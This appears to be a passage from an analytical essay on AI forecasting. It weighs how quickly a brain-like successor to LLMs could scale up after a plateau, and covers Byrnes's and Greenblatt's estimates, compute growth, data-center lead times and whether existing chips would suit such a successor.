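Byrnes also forecasts how much labor and time a new paradigm would need to get from its first clearly impressive results, such as helping with AI research or opening up huge commercial opportunities, to superintelligence. Before those results, it would look like one more academic subfield with a few enthusiasts. He guesses that the gap would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress based on LLMs, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes's estimate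 in calendar time is zero to two years, with zero possible because a single training run might reach both points within a week.

His reason is that the systems would learn differently. LLMs get most of their ability from imitating human text, which made them useful early, but he expects imitation to limit how far they can go. A brain-like system would not have this shortcut. It would have to learn to use language and to do intellectual work that LLMs cannot do, and Byrnes cannot think of any obstacle to superintelligence that it would not already have had to overcome by then. He compares it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but making it much better than any human then takes little more than further training.

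The interval is short partly because Byrnes measures it from the point when the new method first looks impressive. LLMs can already do a lot, so a new method will attract little attention until it does something they can't. The better LLMs get, the more of its development will happen before that point. Thirty person-years of work after that point could follow decades of work before it, and Byrnes does not say that inventing the method will be easy. In June 2025 he wrote that it was "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

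### Why he thinks the history of LLMs is a poor guide

LLMs needed years of improvement after the transformer appeared. If a successor followed the same course, its early versions would need large clusters until researchers had made them efficient. In July 2026 Byrnes added a note about this to his essay, citing his February post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

Byrnes thinks the usual account, that better algorithms have exponentially reduced the compute needed to train LLMs, is misleading. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, and one study put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Byrnes relies mostly on a later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Gundlach and colleagues ran small-scale experiments on the main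 innovations of the period and could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of 10, for a total of less than 100.

Byrnes attributes much of the remainder to scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grows with the size of the model. If the transformer were N times more efficient than the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the scale of 2025, Epoch AI's method would record a tenfold algorithmic improvement between those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm. Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by a factor of about 10 since the transformer, not counting a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data.

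Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that this reduction might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from fitting the software to the machines and 8 from better data. The brain-like system he imagines would not depend on a training corpus, so the factor of 8 would not apply. Leaving out the hardware factor too, the learning algorithm and software fitting together give a factor of about 12.

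MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) gives a very different estimate. It finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This is catch-up progress, though, and developers can train a model that needs less compute partly on the output of a better one. Byrnes counts that as a data improvement, and the first system of a new kind would have no better one to learn from. So both estimates could be roughly right, and neither directly measures how much improvement a successor would need.

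Byrnes says that he has no experience training LLMs and wrote the post quickly, and he doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence either way. He thinks the successor, unlike LLMs, wouldn't get its abilities from training data and would need very little compute, which would let researchers test ideas much faster. The faster testing depends on his low-compute forecast, so it can't also be evidence for that forecast.

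### What would be left of the inheritance

On Byrnes's account, nearly all of the delay before a successor arrives is discovery time. If 2 × 10^22 FLOP is enough, nobody has to scale up from a small run to the largest ones, so the roughly five years that existing chips would save during that scale-up do not matter. The successor would arrive at almost the same date even if every LLM data center closed now.

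In Byrnes's view, a successor would also need little of the capital and talent that a plateau would leave behind, because a project of a few dozen person-years does not require billions of dollars or thousands of engineers. He expects LLMs to help only as ordinary research tools, and thinks progress will come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results openly. He does expect them to build on existing neuroscience. Once people understand in outline how the brain works, they could use some 100,000 papers on its details to fill in the rest. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups would be able to train the new system, which is one reason he is pessimistic about regulating it.

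Existing chips would matter once the successor had been invented. In 2023 Byrnes pointed out that 130,000 RTX 4090s had apparently been sold, mostly to people with gaming PCs, and on his figures each could run one human-level AI. He expects existing chips to be enough for hundreds of millions of copies. At his upper bound of 10^14 FLOP per second for each copy, 100 million copies would need 10^22 FLOP per second, the combined peak speed of ten million H100s. He told Shapira that if human-level AI is possible, so are a million copies that run at a hundred times human speed and communicate directly with one another. The inventors might be a small group that owns almost none of these chips, in which case they or their system would have to rent or seize them.

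### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes in the comments on the essay. He estimated about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a better-resourced group has built powerful AI. He said the estimate was not very stable and that he might raise it a little out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

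Greenblatt thought less extreme jumps were more likely. He gave about a 10% chance that a paradigm shift or similar leap in algorithms would cause a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that such a jump would happen at any point before extremely capable superintelligence. He thinks people who work on AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility. His 3% figure doesn't apply directly to Byrnes's forecast, because Byrnes allows up to two years and Greenblatt's scenario allows two weeks.

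Greenblatt expects people to achieve new abilities first with a great deal of compute and only later with little. An early version of a brain-like algorithm might be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. If the brain uses 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime, that version would need 10^27 FLOP to train, twice the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates. Greenblatt predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Progress in that period would depend on how fast developers could add compute, and he notes that they could add it quickly if the data centers for LLMs were still "lying around". Inherited chips would matter most in this case, because they would let a crude version succeed before anyone had found an efficient one.

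He also expects poor versions of a technology to come before good ones. Developers could get some value from an incomplete form of the new method by combining it with LLMs, or by training it on human examples as well as its own experience, so its effect would blend into existing trends. He thinks a method with a simple core idea can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, yet they took many years of research. He also points out that programs for chess and Go, which AlphaZero mastered, took many years to pass through the range of human ability.

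Finally, Greenblatt argues that people who expected a sudden leap from a small group did not predict the huge investment in AI that came first, whereas people who held the gradual view did. He counts this as evidence of about two to one for the gradual view, which is not enough to change the mind of someone who was very confident in a sudden leap.

### The argument over bottlenecks

Byrnes anticipated much of this. He argues that a smooth path needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove. The bottleneck must let the new paradigm do impressive things that are clearly on the way to human-level AI, but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. An ingredient that was easy to add would not be the bottleneck, and he says he cannot see what else would be.

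Greenblatt points to efficiency. He thinks closing a thousandfold gap with the brain would take a lot of algorithmic work, and he doesn't believe that an outline of how the brain works would supply it all at once. Byrnes expects researchers to do the easy part of that work early, while the method still looks irrelevant, because nobody would start a year-long training run when a few months of engineering could make it much shorter. That is reasonable for a group with ten GPUs, but a lab with 100,000 idle ones has less reason to wait for the engineering and might well run the inefficient version first.

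In his reply about combining the new method with LLMs, Byrnes said he thinks the cortex's algorithm is the essential part, and that LLM developers already know about the brain's other useful components. He also doubts that imitation would help. A person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means rather than repeating it, and he suspects that a built-in habit of repeating would interfere with understanding. Greenblatt answered that what matters is whether developers can make some use of human data, regardless of what the brain does with it.

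Byrnes loosely compared LLMs to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. Greenblatt pointed out that, unlike Byrnes's own account, this analogy suggests that LLMs would automate a substantial share of human work before a new method overtook people, over a year or two and with vast amounts of compute.

Another commenter suggested a different bottleneck. Evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many innovations that were each useful by themselves. If there were, say, 20 of them and each was hard to find, researchers might reach something like human-level AI with half of them and need years to find the rest. Until then, the AI might be very expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes replied that a system without the essential parts would do nothing that LLMs can't,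 so it would still be on the "seemingly irrelevant" side of his threshold. A third participant objected to the evolutionary argument, because people who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until they add the last piece.

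## The view that a plateau would buy real time

Alexander and Byrnes both expect a successor to become very powerful soon after its first impressive results, but both allow that those results could take a long time to arrive. People who think a plateau would buy real time base their case mostly on that wait. Some argue that ideas are scarce and money cannot produce them on demand, and others that LLMs have left the alternatives short of attention and funds. Another argument is that chips, spending and staff cannot keep growing at their present pace much beyond 2030.

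### The shortage of ideas

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, now runs a new AI lab called Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the field has "more companies than ideas". He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling because putting more data and compute into a known recipe gave them a better model, which made it a lower-risk investment than research. He expects current methods to improve for a while and then "peter out", so he thinks the field is back in an age of research, this time with big computers.

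He says research needs ideas, plus the compute and engineering to test them. In the 1990s people had good ideas, but their computers were too small for convincing demonstrations. He thinks compute has now grown enough that a lack of it is no longer the main difficulty. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two GPUs. No experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he guesses would equal about two of today's.

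These examples show that a small machine can be enough to demonstrate the right idea once somebody has it. They are weaker evidence about what it takes to find that idea, because they are all successes and leave out whatever people spent on ideas that failed. Patel raised a related problem when he asked how SSI, if it had fifty ideas, would know which was the next transformer. Researchers had taken up the transformer gradually, as it kept working at larger and larger scales. He cited estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total.

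Sutskever answered that the large companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, so the gap in research compute is smaller than it looks. He also denied that researchers need the maximum scale to prove that a really different method works. The chips built for LLMs would do little to speed up discovery if he is right, but would help researchers tell good ideas from bad ones if Patel is right.

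A shortage of ideas lengthens the time to discovery but not the time to scale up. Sutskever accepts that much more compute helps to build the best system. He expects competitors to follow the first success because they will know that something different is possible, even if they don't know how the winner did it. In 2025 he forecast that a system that learns as well as a person does was 5 to 20 years away, which means between 2030 and 2045. Byrnes, who has a very different view of compute, gave a range of 5 to 25 years that same year.

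A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay argued that the success of LLMs is the only reason anybody expects powerful AI soon, so if LLMs fizzle, there is no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years. Neuroscience is an old field and still has not found the brain's core algorithm, if the brain has one.

The commenter who priced a human lifetime of computation at about $200,000 replied that the price is itself a reason to expect progress. The same computation should cost around $30,000 in five years, and many more groups could then afford to experiment at that scale. But the commenter thought that, without help from LLMs, cheap compute and rising investment justified at most about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years. That leaves at least about a 75% chance of a longer wait, which concedes a lot to the view that a plateau would buy time.

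Past advances in AI suggest a shorter wait. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, updated October 2026), Benjamin Todd says fundamental advances like deep learning or the transformer have come about every ten years. If they arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one is 39% within five years and 63% within ten. Anyone who expects a longer wait needs a reason to think the next advance is unusually hard. The slow progress of neuroscience is such a reason if the successor has to copy the brain, but a much weaker one if the successor is another kind of deep learning.

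### Whether LLMs have held back the alternatives

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, said in a June 2024 interview that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by "probably like 5-10 years". AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people can. Chollet said OpenAI had prompted the leading labs to stop publishing their best research and had set off a burst of enthusiasm for LLMs that left little for anything else. He regards LLMs as an off-ramp on the way to AGI. LeCun has used the same image and made a similar complaint about resources. Sutskever told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and led everyone to do the same thing.

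Chollet did not say how he arrived at 5 to 10 years, and the figure seems hard to check. Sutskever's behavior gives some support to the complaint about publishing. He said he had a lot of opinions about why people learn from so few examples, but declined to share them because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely.

These critics' later moves make the complaint about money look weaker. In an August 2024 talk, Chollet argued that LLMs were improving in some of their weak areas only because of superficial, brittle fixes. According to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post that shares the talk, he then left Google after nine years to found an AI startup. LeCun left Meta to build a company around his own approach. Sutskever said that SSI was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion when Meta offered to buy it, and that he refused. So investors do fund alternatives,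 although the sums are small beside what the frontier labs spend. LeCun also seems to expect faster progress than he once did. In 2024 he thought his research plan would need at least a decade, and probably much more, to reach human-level AI. 80,000 Hours reports that he now expects AGI in "several years".

The larger difficulty is that the argument describes what happens while LLMs are doing well. If they have drawn people and money away from the alternatives, a plateau should send some of them back. Chollet's claim would then explain why no successor has arrived yet, but it would also imply that the search will speed up once LLMs stall. Alexander makes a similar prediction from the opposite side because he thinks the labs have neglected alternatives they did not need. Two more commenters on Byrnes's essay drew conclusions that some advocates of AI regulation would find uncomfortable. One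 suggested that people who want to delay AGI should welcome the hype about LLMs. The other argued that limits on compute might bring AGI sooner, because labs that couldn't buy bigger training runs would have to innovate.

However, LLMs could keep crowding out rival approaches during a plateau. Sutskever expects that companies whose models have stalled could still earn "stupendous revenue", though perhaps not large profits. That revenue would give a lab good reason to keep its engineers on its existing product. Byrnes concedes that newcomers would also struggle for notice until they did something LLMs can't, because stalled LLMs would still write good code and solve hard mathematical problems. But he expects a successor to need little money, so on his account crowding out matters less than it would if a successor needed expensive experiments from the beginning.

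### Why growth should slow around 2030

The resources behind AI have grown much faster than the economy that supplies them, so the growth has to slow at some point. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized a version of this argument in 2024. Todd made it in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), concluding that AI would probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or slow significantly, and he repeats that conclusion in the October 2026 update.

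Todd estimates that the compute available for training and running AI is growing about threefold a year and can keep doing so until at least 2028. By then a lab could train a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4, but another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars. Chip supply is a harder limit than money. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, used to devote most of its advanced capacity to phones, so AI companies could grow by taking a larger share. According to 80,000 Hours, they now take around half. One more doubling would use up the rest, and after that supply could grow only as fast as TSMC built new chip factories.

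Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. A lab that needs up to $30 million of computing can rent it almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of GPUs takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. Spending $10 billion to $30 billion requires a very large data center and perhaps a power plant, which take two to three years to build. Spending around $300 billion requires new fabs, which take four to five years. Investors are unlikely to commit a thousand times more money at once. They prefer to scale up about tenfold, see what the result earns, and then decide again, so longer lead times delay each round of investment.

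Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute investment adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would postpone that to around 2035. Builders can sometimes go much faster, though. xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. Epoch also says the added delay could be much shorter than its best guess.

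The slowdown has not arrived yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record for a single data center has doubled every seven months, or more than tripled each year.

Slower growth in inputs would slow discovery as well as scale-up. Epoch expects labs would run fewer or smaller experiments and find new algorithms more slowly. Todd argues that people are most likely to discover more powerful AI while compute and labor are growing fastest. Alexander's forecast also depends on growth, because he counts on added researchers to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If the research workforce stopped growing, advances would come less often. The effect would take time to appear. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post by Vladimir Nesov about AI hardware, guessed that if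 labs stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

### One large jump, then slower growth

Nesov gives the clearest calculation of how fast the largest training systems are growing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips with a combined speed of 7 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, with a combined speed of about 1.1 × 10^21. That is roughly a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. About 1.4-fold of the annual growth comes from chips that do more arithmetic per dollar, and the rest comes from higher spending.

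At the same pace, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay for unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending stops growing, only the 1.4-fold improvement remains. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years.

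Commenters disputed how sharp the slowdown would be. One expected the world to keep making 1.3 times as many AI chips each year, each 1.2 times as good, for 1.56-fold annual growth. They added that chip designers' profit margins should shrink when demand stops soaring. Nesov replied that eliminating the avoidable margins would save less than three of the 22 years. Epoch's lead-time forecast implies a much milder slowdown. Spending would rise from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035, or about 1.5-fold a year, so compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year if price-performance keeps improving 1.4-fold.

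| Assumption | Growth in compute per year | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, pace of 2022 to 2028 | 3.55-fold | 1.8 years | 6 years |
| Implied by Epoch AI's lead times | 2.1-fold | 3 years | 10 years |
| Commenter, more and better chips | 1.56-fold | 5 years | 17 years |
| Nesov, spending stops growing | 1.4-fold | 7 years | 22 to 23 years |

Nesov's pessimistic case suits a plateau best, because investors would then have the least reason to spend more. On his figures, the largest training run of 2028 would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. This figure is reasonable, since *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an older Epoch forecast, projected that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be possible by 2030.

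Suppose LLMs stall and somebody demonstrates a successor in 2034 with a 10^22 FLOP run. The largest possible run would by then have grown 1.4-fold a year for six years, to about 3.8 × 10^29 FLOP, so the successor would be 7.6 tenfold steps behind. At three to four months a step, as in the earlier calculation, it would catch up in 23 to 30 months, some time in 2036. If it had to start from nothing and grow fivefold a year, it would take nearly eleven years. So slower growth in compute would not prevent a fast scale-up.

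The slowdown matters after the successor has caught up, when each further tenfold increase in compute would take about seven years instead of less than two. Whether this delays the danger depends on how much compute the successor needs to become dangerous. If it needs 10^24 FLOP, Carlsmith's central figure for a human lifetime, existing systems exceed the requirement many thousands of times over. If it learned as inefficiently as LLMs do and needed 10^30, the largest systems would reach that size in about 2037, when the successor would barely have finished catching up. If it needed 10^32, they would reach that size in about 2050 on Nesov's assumption, twelve years later than at the pace of the 2020s, but a successor that needed this much would be using compute very inefficiently.

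It also requires investors to keep spending flat after the successor has started to work, which seems unlikely if the results are impressive. If spending rose, Epoch's lead times would limit growth. New data centers would take a year or more to add capacity and new fabs four or five, so the successor would face a pause of a few years. That might still be valuable, but it is much shorter than the decades that the 22-year figure suggests, and it would come after the first very large system of the new kind existed.

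### How long ten or twenty years is

In 2025 Byrnes defended something like his earlier claim that ten or twenty years is ample time for new techniques. He was arguing against a sceptic who put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. The sceptic agreed that a paradigm better than LLMs would come eventually, but thought it extremely unlikely that one could go from conception to working AGI in seven years, even if somebody found it soon.

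In reply to the sceptic, Byrnes pointed to LLMs, which were the subject of only a paper or two in 2018. Within roughly seven years, there were about 40,000 papers on them, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, and they could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A forecast of this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. He suggested starting from about even odds that a new paradigm would take seven years or less, and widening the range from there. He thinks a successor could develop even faster than this comparison suggests, because it would start with far more compute, better software tools and many more experts than LLMs had in 2018.

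The sceptic had two good replies. The first was that the argument assumes LLMs have not reached AGI, so their first seven years show that a paradigm can progress very quickly, but not that it can reach AGI. The second was that other precedents are slower. About four decades passed between the invention of backpropagation, the procedure most neural networks use to learn from their errors, and AlexNet. But by Sutskever's point about the 1990s, a successor to LLMs would not have to wait decades for computers big enough to show that it worked. The sceptic eventually said that the seven-year estimate was an intuition from watching progress in AI, and Byrnes described his own evidence as suggestive.

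Byrnes does not deny that a plateau would delay very powerful AI. He objects to people who hear that LLMs will stall and conclude that nobody needs to prepare. Somebody who thinks a plateau would probably delay such AI by ten or fifteen years does not disagree with him about dates, but would need a separate argument to show that the danger is too remote to work on now.

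## Whether the chips and data centers would suit a successor and be free for it

Forecasts of a fast scale-up usually assume that a successor would run on existing accelerators about as well as LLMs do, and that its developers could get enough of them. Either assumption could be wrong. A brain-like method might run on a GPU at a thousandth of the chip's rated speed, and companies that sell access to LLMs might have no chips to spare.

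### What accelerators do well

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of weights and passes on the result. Each number in the result is a separate sum, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on different sums at once. The *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives this parallelism as the reason accelerators are so much more effective for AI than ordinary processors (CPUs). CPUs are better at programs with many branches, where each step depends on the one before.

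The arithmetic units also need a steady supply of data. An H100's memory delivers about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second, so the chip has to do about 300 operations for every byte it loads to reach its peak of about 10^15 operations a second. Dense matrix multiplication, in which nearly every number in the matrix matters, comes close to this because the chip loads a block of weights once and applies it to many inputs.

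Large training runs also depend on fast links between chips, since thousands of them have to combine their results at every training step. H100s in the same server exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes a second, while those in different servers exchange it at about 50.

Even LLMs run well below the chips' rated speed. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) reports that today's AI chips often sustain less than half their peak throughput during inference (running a finished model), because they heat up and slow down. Etched sells a competing chip, but its figure is consistent with real training runs, which reach about a third of peak speed.

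### Other deep-learning architectures and world models

These chips would mostly suit successors that are still many-layered networks. Mamba, a 2023 design, keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each word with all earlier ones as a transformer does, but it still spends most of its time on large matrix multiplications. LeCun's JEPA systems are also many-layered networks, often transformers, and learn from images and video. Training on video would put more load on storage and on the CPUs that decode the footage, but the accelerators would do much the same work as now.

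Today's AI chips already run models other than LLMs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists image and sound generation, biology, robotics and social media recommender systems. These uses show that the chips can serve many purposes, but they are weaker evidence that the chips would suit other architectures, because many of these models use transformers.

Not all deep learning methods suit GPUs and TPUs, as capsule networks show. Researchers proposed these networks in 2017 to help image-recognition systems cope with rotated objects and with the way parts make up a whole. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) draws on a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that capsule networks' unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Hooker takes no position on whether capsule networks were a good idea, but researchers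 who wanted to find out had to use slow hardware or first write a lot of specialized software.

### Learning from experience in simulators

A system that learns by acting needs an environment, such as a game, a simulated body or a computer with software on it. Most of these environments are ordinary branching programs that run on CPUs. In 2018 OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota 2 on 256 GPUs and about 128,000 CPU cores, or 500 cores per GPU. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s has 112 cores, or 14 per GPU. If a successor needed the same ratio as OpenAI's 2018 system, a data center full of these servers would have only about 3 percent of the CPU cores required to match its GPUs.

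The need for CPUs is a smaller problem than it looks. Cloud companies own many CPUs for other purposes, and a lab that needs more can buy them without waiting for new technology. Developers have also rewritten many physics simulators to run on GPUs. Training LLM agents to write software already requires running huge numbers of programs for them to work on, so the frontier labs have had to solve part of the problem.

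In the physical world, by contrast, a thousand robots produce a thousand robot-hours of experience every hour, however many accelerators are available. Someone who thinks, as Venkatesh Rao does, that AI needs a body could reasonably expect most of the inherited chips to sit idle while the robots learned, unless simulated experience was a good enough substitute.

### Sparse and brain-like methods

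The chips are least suited to methods that imitate how the brain sends signals, through a few of its connections at a time and at irregular moments. A program that copied this directly would have to fetch each active connection's strength and the address it leads to, perhaps six bytes in all, to do one multiplication and one addition. An H100's memory can supply at most about 5.6 × 10^11 such connections a second, so the chip would perform about 10^12 operations a second, a thousandth of its peak.

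A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay argued that understanding and manipulating a three-dimensional world, as humans and other smart animals do, takes a very large number of connections, many of them long-range, so that a signal can get from any neuron to any other in a few hops. A single GPU can do plenty of arithmetic but has far less of this connectivity than a brain. The commenter added that better architectures often show their advantage only above a certain size, and concluded that nobody with just a GPU or two will do anything dangerous with a new paradigm. On this view, superhuman Go play is not a counterexample, because a small flat board doesn't require such wiring.

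This objection is strong against Byrnes's single gaming GPU if the successor has to copy the brain's connections one by one. Byrnes thinks it doesn't have to, because he thinks everything a brain has learned would fit in 12.5 gigabytes. The objection is much weaker against a data center. The middle of Carlsmith's range for the brain is 10^14 signals a second. Even at a thousandth of peak speed, about 180 H100s could match that rate, and 100,000 could process a 30-year life (10^9 seconds) of those signals in about three weeks.

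The three-week estimate assumes that the links between chips are fast enough. If every signal had to travel between servers as a separate four-byte message, each chip would need to send about 2.2 × 10^12 bytes a second over a link that carries 5 × 10^10, and the work would take two and a half years. Engineers could greatly reduce the traffic, because one neuron's signal serves thousands of connections and needs to reach each chip only once. The commenter is right that long-range wiring could be the limiting factor, but the delay would probably be months rather than decades.

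Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. A brain-like network with 10^14 connections, at six bytes each, would need 600 terabytes of memory, or 7,500 H100s. A site with 100,000 H100s could hold 13 such networks. If each copy of a successor instead needed 10^15 FLOP per second of dense arithmetic, and each H100 delivered 4 × 10^14, the same site could run 40,000 copies. A poor fit would therefore delay the first brain-like system only modestly, but could reduce the number of copies by a factor of thousands.

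### Waiting for a new chip

A successor's developers could also design a chip for it. Hooker cites a 2019 estimate that developing a next-generation chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million. Etched's experience suggests that the time estimate is still about right but the cost estimate is now too low. The company went from its first funding to a working chip in just under three years. By June 2026 it had raised $800 million and employed more than 400 engineers, although the money also paid for complete server racks and their software.

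Adding two to three years to the 14 to 19 months of tenfold steps would give a scale-up of 3.2 to 4.6 years. That is much slower than Alexander imagines, but shorter than the 6.7 years that a fivefold annual climb from a small start would take. The new chip could use today's accelerator factories and data centers, but Hooker puts the lead time for chips based on new materials at 10 to 20 years.

### The hardware lottery

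Researchers look for successors on GPUs, which favors ideas that suit GPUs. Hooker's best example of how hardware steers research is deep learning itself. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but they relied on matrix multiplication, which ran poorly on CPUs because they had to wait for data from memory. Most of the specialized AI machines of the period suited programs built from logical rules, as did the leading programming languages for AI, LISP and Prolog. Deep networks took off only after researchers found in the 2000s that GPUs, sold for video games, were good at matrix arithmetic. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

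The same pressure now favors whatever runs on Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that AI research papers will mention chips 49,339 times this year, just above the 2024 peak, with Nvidia as the default. A method that wins acceptance in this environment will nearly always run well on accelerators, which supports Alexander's assumption that a lab could scale it quickly.

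However, the same pressure could delay the discovery. If the missing idea is a sparse or brain-like method, small tests on GPUs will make it look slow and weak, and most researchers will drop it. So although the inherited chips would speed the scale-up of methods that suit them, they would lengthen the search for those that don't. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) names the transformer as the current favorite and text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several passes instead of writing one word at a time, as a possible loser. The example is not very convincing, since most text-diffusion models use transformer networks and run well on GPUs.

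It is hard to say how much delay the hardware lottery causes. Hooker admits that the evidence is thin, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. She also wrote in 2020 that bigger networks were giving diminishing returns in many subfields, and compared the effort to building a ladder to the moon. Labs have since trained LLMs with thousands of times more compute, and the models have become much more capable. Her argument that chipmakers serve proven methods has held up better. She expected them to support some kinds of sparse network, because customers already wanted to compress their deep networks, and to neglect methods without a market. A successor would therefore get its own chips only after it had shown commercial promise on chips designed for other methods.

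### Chips built only for transformers

More specialized chips would be less useful to a successor, and some companies have tried to build them. In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. Its chief executive, Gavin Uberti, said in Analytics India Magazine's *Etched Takes a Risky Bet on Transformers to Topple NVIDIA* that accelerators from NVIDIA or Google are "flexible", while his could run only "this one very narrow class of model". A chip that runs one algorithm can leave out most of the circuits that control which instruction comes next and use the space for arithmetic. Etched claimed in its announcement that Sohu would reach over 90% of its peak speed, compared with about 30% for a GPU.

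Etched has since widened its aim beyond transformers. In June 2026 it described its products as "frontier inference systems". AI Magazine's *Etched Emerges From Stealth With Working Chip, $800M Raised* reports that the systems run Mamba as well as the LLMs DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. The investment firm Kleiner Perkins says the company's original bet on transformers "expanded to inference more broadly" as the market changed. The first rack went to the trading firm Jane Street in summer 2026, according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation*.

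The company Taalas has gone further in the opposite direction and makes chips for a single model. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* describes its first product, which has the small LLM Llama 3.1 8B wired into the silicon. It produces 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each user, almost ten times as fast as the best alternative by the company's own measurements. Taalas says it can turn a previously unseen model into hardware in two months. These chips could not train or run a successor, but a firm that had finished training one might be able to have it wired into new chips within months, if it was the kind of network that Taalas can handle.

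Specialized chips are still a tiny part of the total. Etched has about $1 billion in customer contracts, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend more than 700 times that in 2026 alone. The share could grow, because Raghuram and Wang (2026) argue in *How to Win the Largest Market in AI* that people pay for flexible machines while a kind of work is still changing, then move to machines built for one job once the work is large and stable. They are investors and have an interest in the prediction, but their reasoning is sensible, and it complicates the idea of an overhang. If LLMs stopped improving, the models that companies run would change less from year to year, and wiring models into silicon is most worthwhile when they change little. A long plateau could therefore leave a successor with more chips that are harder to reuse.

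### How much hardware there is

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's accelerators in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The unit ignores memory and links, so it is a good guide to what the fleet could do for another dense network but a poor one for a brain-like method.

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 million and 16 million of them were probably in operation, and the rest were still on their way into data centers. The stock had roughly tripled during the year, and Epoch expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports Epoch's January 2026 estimate that the chips sold by then needed more than 10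 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption.

The largest sites each hold hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana had around 500,000 at the end of 2025. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 across its two Colossus data centers and planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million. In September 2026 Epoch ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts.

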